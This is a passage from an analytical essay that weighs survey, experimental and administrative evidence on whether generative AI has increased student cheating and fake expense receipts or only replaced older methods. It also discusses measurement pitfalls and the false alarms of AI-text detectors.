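### The rate that would settle it

The decisive statistic for receipts is the number of fakes per 10,000 submitted, measured over time at the same companies with the same detection methods. The rate matters because a company that sends twice as many people on business trips will receive more fake receipts even if its staff are as honest as before.

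The rate of detected fakes can rise while the true rate stays the same, because detection software keeps improving. AppZen describes its own detection methods as "still evolving and improving." Suppose employees submit a million receipts a year and 200 are fake each year, or 2 per 10,000. If the software catches half of the fakes in the first year and 80% in the second, the detected rate rises from 1.0 to 1.6 per 10,000, and fakes appear to have become more common. AppZen could avoid this error by running its current software on old receipts, which it says it keeps in large numbers.

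The same software may catch one kind of fake more often than another. Suppose it catches 80% of template fakes and 20% of AI fakes. If there are 200 fake receipts and all the forgers switch from templates to AI, the number detected falls from 160 to 40 although nobody has become more honest. An auditor can correct for this by planting 100 known fakes of each kind among the genuine receipts to measure the catch rates, then dividing the number of detected fakes of each kind by its catch rate. In this example, that gives 200 both before and after the switch.

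Fakes are so rare that an auditor would need about 800,000 receipts from each year to distinguish reliably between a rate of 1 per 10,000 and a rate of 1.5 per 10,000. That is too many to check by hand, but it is about the number AppZen's average customer processed annually in 2019. AppZen published several rates per 10,000 that year, so it can calculate this kind of rate.

The rate of fake receipts should be reported with the share of employees who submit at least one, because the rate can rise when more employees cheat or when the same employees cheat more often.

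| Fakes per 10,000 receipts | Share of employees who submit any | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Substitution |
| Up | Flat | Existing cheats cheat more often |
| Up | Up | New people forge receipts |
| Flat | Up | More people forge, but each does so less often |

People who start forging receipts may already have been cheating in other ways. A worker who used to submit the same taxi receipt twice might now generate a second one, which would raise both numbers without making her any less honest. The auditor would therefore have to count duplicates and disguised personal purchases too.

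Employers can also roughly gauge fraud without detection software, as the US tax authority did when seven million dependents vanished from tax returns. When a company starts taking receipts directly from merchants, fake claims should disappear from its books, along with some genuine ones that employees no longer bother to make. If small meal claims fell much further at companies that made the change in 2026 than at similar companies that made it in 2024, the extra drop would roughly measure the fakes AI had added.

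## Student cheating before and after ChatGPT

Student surveys offer the longest record for judging whether AI makes people cheat more or only replaces older ways of cheating. Researchers have asked students about cheating for decades, and some kept asking the same questions after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Handing in a chatbot's essay as one's own is fabrication, as is faking a receipt, but nobody has published the rate of fake receipts over time.

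### How common cheating was before chatbots

About 64% of the more than 70,000 high school students surveyed between 2002 and 2015 said they had cheated on a test, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024). In the education magazine Kappan, Victor Lee, Denise Pope and Sarah Miles cite studies in which more than 80% of high school students admitted some kind of cheating. In a 2020 study of 840 undergraduates mentioned by Social Science Space, 32% had cheated in some way on an exam.

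These figures differ partly because the survey questions differ. Copying one homework answer counts as cheating in a broad survey but not in one about tests. If 80% of high school students already cheat in some way, at most 20% can start. Easier tools would then mostly lead students who already cheat to do so more often or more seriously, and a survey that counts only how many students have ever cheated would not show this.

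### The same questions after ChatGPT's release

*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared anonymous surveys taken at three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Self-reported cheating stayed relatively stable overall, though some types changed more than others.

Challenge Success, a nonprofit that Pope co-founded, has a much larger set of surveys, covering more than 350,000 high school students. The surveys ask about particular acts, such as copying from another student's paper, and avoid the word "cheating." One question asks whether, in the past month, students paraphrased or copied a few sentences without giving the source. In 2019, between 21% and 30.1% said yes, depending on whether they attended a private, public or charter school. In 2023, the range was 24.8% to 31.2%. Lee, Pope and Miles regard the difference as noise.

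The copying question may miss cheating with AI. A student who hands in a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote hasn't copied it from a source in the usual sense, and could honestly answer no. Stable answers show that the old kind of copying continued, but AI cheating could have added to it.

Later surveys asked about AI directly. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports on 4,354 students at six US high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that the spread of AI had not altered patterns of cheating. In winter 2024, Challenge Success began asking students how often they had used a chatbot as an unauthorized aid on a test, quiz or assignment. Its paper *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares responses from 13,524 students in early 2024, 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in fall 2025. Unauthorized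 chatbot use rose slightly, while most other kinds of cheating stayed about as common as they had been for a decade.

These results are averages of how often students did each thing, so they would also rise if students who already cheated did so more often. But the AI question was first asked more than a year after ChatGPT's release, too late to measure the initial jump.

Many students believe that AI cheating is widespread. Education Week (2026) reports that six in ten students think it happens regularly at their school. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and that 76% of those users think the same. In Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone’s Doing It*, two brothers say that most of their classmates now cheat most of the time. These beliefs are impressions of other people's behavior, and someone who sees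 a classmate using ChatGPT may not know what the teacher allowed.

### Any use, forbidden use and handing in generated text

Headline figures on students and AI often mix up any use of the tools, use that the school forbids, and submitting generated text as one's own work. The UK's Higher Education Policy Institute has asked about several kinds of use each year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the latest results, from a polling company's December 2025 survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates.

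| What students said they had done | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Used generative AI to help with assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| Generated text, then edited it and put it into assessed work | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Put generated text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |

In the latest survey, nearly all students reported using AI for assessed work, and about one in eight reported pasting its text straight in. Most of the others reported milder uses. For example, 61% of students had asked AI to explain a concept and 49% had used it to summarize an article.

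The 12% is four times the figure from two years earlier, but the survey counts students who have ever pasted in AI text. Undergraduates who answered in late 2025 had up to three years in which to do it, while those in the 2024 report had little more than one. The share could therefore rise even if no more students did it in any given year.

The survey doesn't measure forbidden AI use, because it had no question about what students' courses allowed. Stephenson and Armstrong note that universities encourage or require many students to use AI in assessments.

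In May 2026, Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published in Science the largest attempt to measure students' forbidden use of generative AI. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities answered a survey in spring 2024. About two-thirds used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all the students surveyed, had cheated with it.

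The researchers asked indirectly to make honest answers easier. In one common version of this technique, half the respondents say how many of four harmless statements are true of them, without saying which. The other half do the same with a fifth statement added, "I have used AI to cheat," so no one has to admit to it directly. If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 1.89, about 9% have used AI to cheat.

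Indirect questions don't reveal cheating by students who don't realize they broke a rule, which Chirikov gives as one reason the estimate is conservative. The answers are also more than two years old. A critique in Times Higher Education adds that differences between subjects may reflect the wording of the question, because some courses use multiple-choice tests and others assign essays or code.

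### Admissions essays that applicants promised to write themselves

Researchers can examine what students submit instead of relying on what they say. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzed 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants had to write five essays and sign a statement that they had received no prohibited writing or translation help. From 2023, the statement also ruled out generative AI.

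Isley and colleagues ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for stylistic signs of AI writing, and counted only those it classified as AI-written with high confidence. It flagged virtually none from 2020 to 2022, but in 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one flagged essay. The share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones.

More than half of the applicants thus appear to have broken a rule they had signed. The statement may have deterred others, but we can't tell without a comparison group that signed nothing. The admissions office didn't use detection software, so applicants ran little risk of formal punishment. But officers could often recognize AI writing and rated it lower. After adjusting for other differences, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points.

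Some applicants had surely paid consultants or asked friends to write their essays before ChatGPT, and a detector can't reveal that. But for the rise to be pure substitution, more than half would have had to be getting such help already. That is unlikely, because grammar, style and clarity improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants, and would have improved much less if those applicants had already had skilled help.

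This is stronger evidence of expansion than anything in the company records, but it may not apply to ordinary coursework, because admission to a competitive program is worth more than a good mark on weekly homework. GPTZero's "AI written" category also includes text that a person drafted and an AI rewrote, so some of these applicants had probably written a first version themselves.

Rising grades suggest heavy AI use in coursework, but they don't show how much of it was forbidden, because permitted use would also have raised grades. *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (Groves, 2026) describes another study by Chirikov, of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university. In courses where AI could do much of the writing, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level.

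The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* describes one class at Brown University in which half of students' apparent knowledge disappeared on an exam without access to AI. An in-person exam also prevents students from using notes or getting help from friends, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

### Whether having a chatbot at hand leads to cheating

In Chirikov's survey, 26% of daily AI users had used AI to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov says he doesn't know whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

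*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 210 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students spent up to 35 minutes learning about a topic and writing an essay, and a randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. All the students then took a short test without outside help, and each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes.

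In the March 2026 version of the paper, 5% of the students who had not been allowed AI broke the rules during a test, according to proctors or the students' later admissions. The rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among those who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes suggested that exposure to AI may weaken respect for rules against using it.

The computer setup suggests another explanation. Students in the AI group had ChatGPT open and logged in from the start, while the others had Google. If the tab was still open during the test, the AI group could cheat with one click, so the difference may reflect how easy cheating was rather than weaker respect for rules. Some students may also have been confused when the experimenters banned a tool they had just permitted.

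There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. It amounts to roughly a dozen extra rule-breakers, and each group worked in its own room, so differences between proctors could have affected it. In the October 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes still report that AI access improved learning, but the abstract and introduction no longer mention cheating.

### Copied homework, plagiarism and bought essays

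If AI were replacing older ways to cheat, those should become less common. The nonprofit Challenge Success found that working together on assignments meant to be done alone declined, as did copying homework, though by less. These had historically been the two most common forms of cheating. Challenge Success suggests that chatbots may be replacing help from friends. However, it surveyed a new set of students each time, so it can't show that the students who stopped copying were the ones who started using AI.

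The evidence on whole papers also suggests that students substituted AI for older ways of cheating. Nine in ten high school students told Challenge Success in 2023–24 and 2024–25 that they hadn't had AI complete an entire paper. Lee, Pope and Miles say research suggests a similar minority handed in copied papers long before AI, including some bought from websites or classmates.

The Guardian's *Revealed* reports almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating involving AI at British universities in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. The Guardian also reports that traditional plagiarism fell as AI cases rose. The table shows proven cases per 1,000 students, with the second year projected from partial figures.

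| Type of cheating | 2023–24 | 2024–25, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism | 15.2 | 8.5 |
| AI misuse | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Total of the two | 20.3 | 16.0 |

Plagiarism was on course to fall by 6.7 cases per 1,000, while AI misuse was on course to rise by only 2.4. Either fewer students cheated, or some switched to a method that universities find harder to prove. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) explains that AI use is harder to prove because plagiarism software looks for passages that match a database of published and previously submitted texts, and an AI-written essay is usually new text that matches nothing. A student who used to paste from a website and now pastes from ChatGPT may therefore no longer appear in the records.

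The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard each university looks for cheating. The Guardian asked 155 universities for figures and 131 replied, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* reports that suspected AI cases at the University of Sheffield rose from six to 92 in a year, and that 79 of them led to penalties. Queen Mary University of London had 89 suspected cases and penalized all of them. The University of East Anglia declined to break its cases down by type because of the cost, according to its *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence*.

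Even the projected 7.5 cases per 1,000 is less than 1% of students, while 12% of the undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey had at some time pasted AI text into assessed work. Some of the 12% had permission, and the projection covers only one year, but universities probably catch only a small part of the cheating. AppZen's count of fake receipts and Emburse's survey of workers show a similar gap.

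Paid essay services ought to be losing customers to free chatbots, but reliable sales figures don't seem to exist. Surveys are a poor substitute because students underreport cheating. The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, from a newsletter about academic cheating, cites Australian research in which two and a half times as many students admitted submitting ghostwritten work when they had an incentive to tell the truth. Without a reliable count from before 2022, a later fall in essay buying is hard to measure. Free chatbots are also available to students who wouldn't pay for an essay, so the essay trade could shrink while more students hand in work they didn't write.

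### How students explain their use of AI

Many students see a chatbot as a helper. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Education, Pope says that students in focus groups ask why they can't use ChatGPT for the kind of help a parent or tutor would give, short of writing the paper word for word. She points out that schools never counted a parent's help as cheating. Self-concept maintenance predicts this kind of recategorizing, though the students may simply be right.

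Unclear rules make recategorizing easier. Lee, Pope and Miles describe policies that differ between teachers of the same course. They also describe a student who solves a math problem, checks the answer with AI and, if still lost, studies the AI's solution. Some teachers would welcome this and others would object, particularly if the homework counted toward a grade. CoSN, an association for school technology leaders, describes a study that asked 12 high school students and 16 writing teachers to judge four ways a student might use ChatGPT on an essay. Lee, Pope and Miles cite the study as evidence that both teachers and students are sometimes unsure what counts as cheating.

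If students cheat only as far as they can excuse it, they should use AI heavily where the rules are vague and rarely where it is obviously cheating. The surveys show roughly this pattern. In 2024–25, 49% of Challenge Success's respondents used AI to generate ideas and 40% to revise or improve their work, while about 10% had it complete a whole paper. In the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, most students opposed letting a chatbot write an entire paper but supported using one to get started or explain a concept.

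Other explanations also fit. Much of the milder use is allowed, so students have nothing to excuse. Fear of getting caught may also keep them from pasting in whole essays. Of the British undergraduates, 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI. A better test would impose the same ban on AI in several classes, spell it out in some and leave it vague in others, and compare what students handed in.

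The master's applicants are harder to explain with the theory, because their rule was explicit and most of them seem to have broken it. They could have told themselves that AI was only correcting their English. That excuse would be easiest for international applicants, who used AI the most. But if people can excuse breaking a promise they have just signed, the wish to feel honest is a weak restraint in this setting.

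More British students also now consider it acceptable to put AI text directly into assessed work. The share rose from 3% in the 2024 survey to 15% in the latest one, slightly more than the 12% who had done it. Students may have started pasting because they came to see it as acceptable, or they may have changed their minds after doing it. The survey can't show which came first because it samples different students each year. If they changed their minds afterward, self-image would slow the spread of cheating without stopping it.

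Some students know they are cheating and do it anyway. Social Science Space applies the idea of "techniques of neutralization," the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza's term for the excuses people make for acts they know to be wrong. Chirikov points to competition for grades and internships, and to the cost of a degree, which pushes students to finish quickly. He also mentions how easy cheating is, since a student can replace an all-nighter with less than 30 minutes of work. That explanation is closer to the cost-benefit rule than to any theory of self-image.

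### Under-reporting and false alarms

Students understate their use of AI even when it is allowed. At Middlebury, 16% of the students with access to AI said they had used it to draft text, according to the March version of the paper. ChatGPT's logs showed that 29% had, according to the October version.

The Cheat Sheet reports a Japanese study in which cheating with ChatGPT was nearly three times as common as students admitted. It applies that ratio to an average of 39% from other surveys and concludes that AI cheating is nearly universal. Three times 39% is 117%, so the ratio can't hold for all of those surveys. Applied to the British survey's 12%, it would give about 36%, but that assumes British students hid as much as the Japanese students did, even though the British question didn't mention cheating.

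Under-reporting distorts comparisons over time less if students hide about as much each year, but they may not. In the British survey, the share of students deterred from using AI by the risk of being accused of cheating fell from 53% to 42% in a year, so students may also have become more willing to admit using it. That could explain part of the rise from 8% to 12% in the share who reported pasting AI text.

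Detection software, by contrast, can flag honest work. At Middlebury, a commercial detector classified 12.8% of the text written by students without AI access as AI-generated. A week later, when nobody had access, it flagged 4.1% of the same group's text. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the topics or prompts may explain some of the false alarms, and that people may also have begun to write more like chatbots.

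False alarms are unlikely to explain the admissions result. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged 4% of human-written essays. With five essays each, about 18% of honest applicants would have at least one flagged, and the true share of applicants with an AI-written essay in 2025 would be about 46% rather than 56%. The near-zero rate before ChatGPT suggests the false-alarm rate was below 4%, and detectors also miss some AI text.

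Changes in vocabulary are a cruder sign of AI use. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Mak and Walasek on eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve" and "crucial." Students used these words much more often in 2024 than in 2023, then less often in 2025, possibly because they were hiding their use of AI. A count of such words could therefore fall while AI use kept rising.

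Many major British and American universities now warn staff against relying on AI detectors, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), although two-thirds of American teachers in a 2024 survey used them regularly. Several students told Stephenson and Armstrong that they worried about false accusations, and one avoided certain words because of this. Lee, Pope and Miles have heard of students who were wrongly accused and then began using AI to alter their own writing to avoid another accusation.
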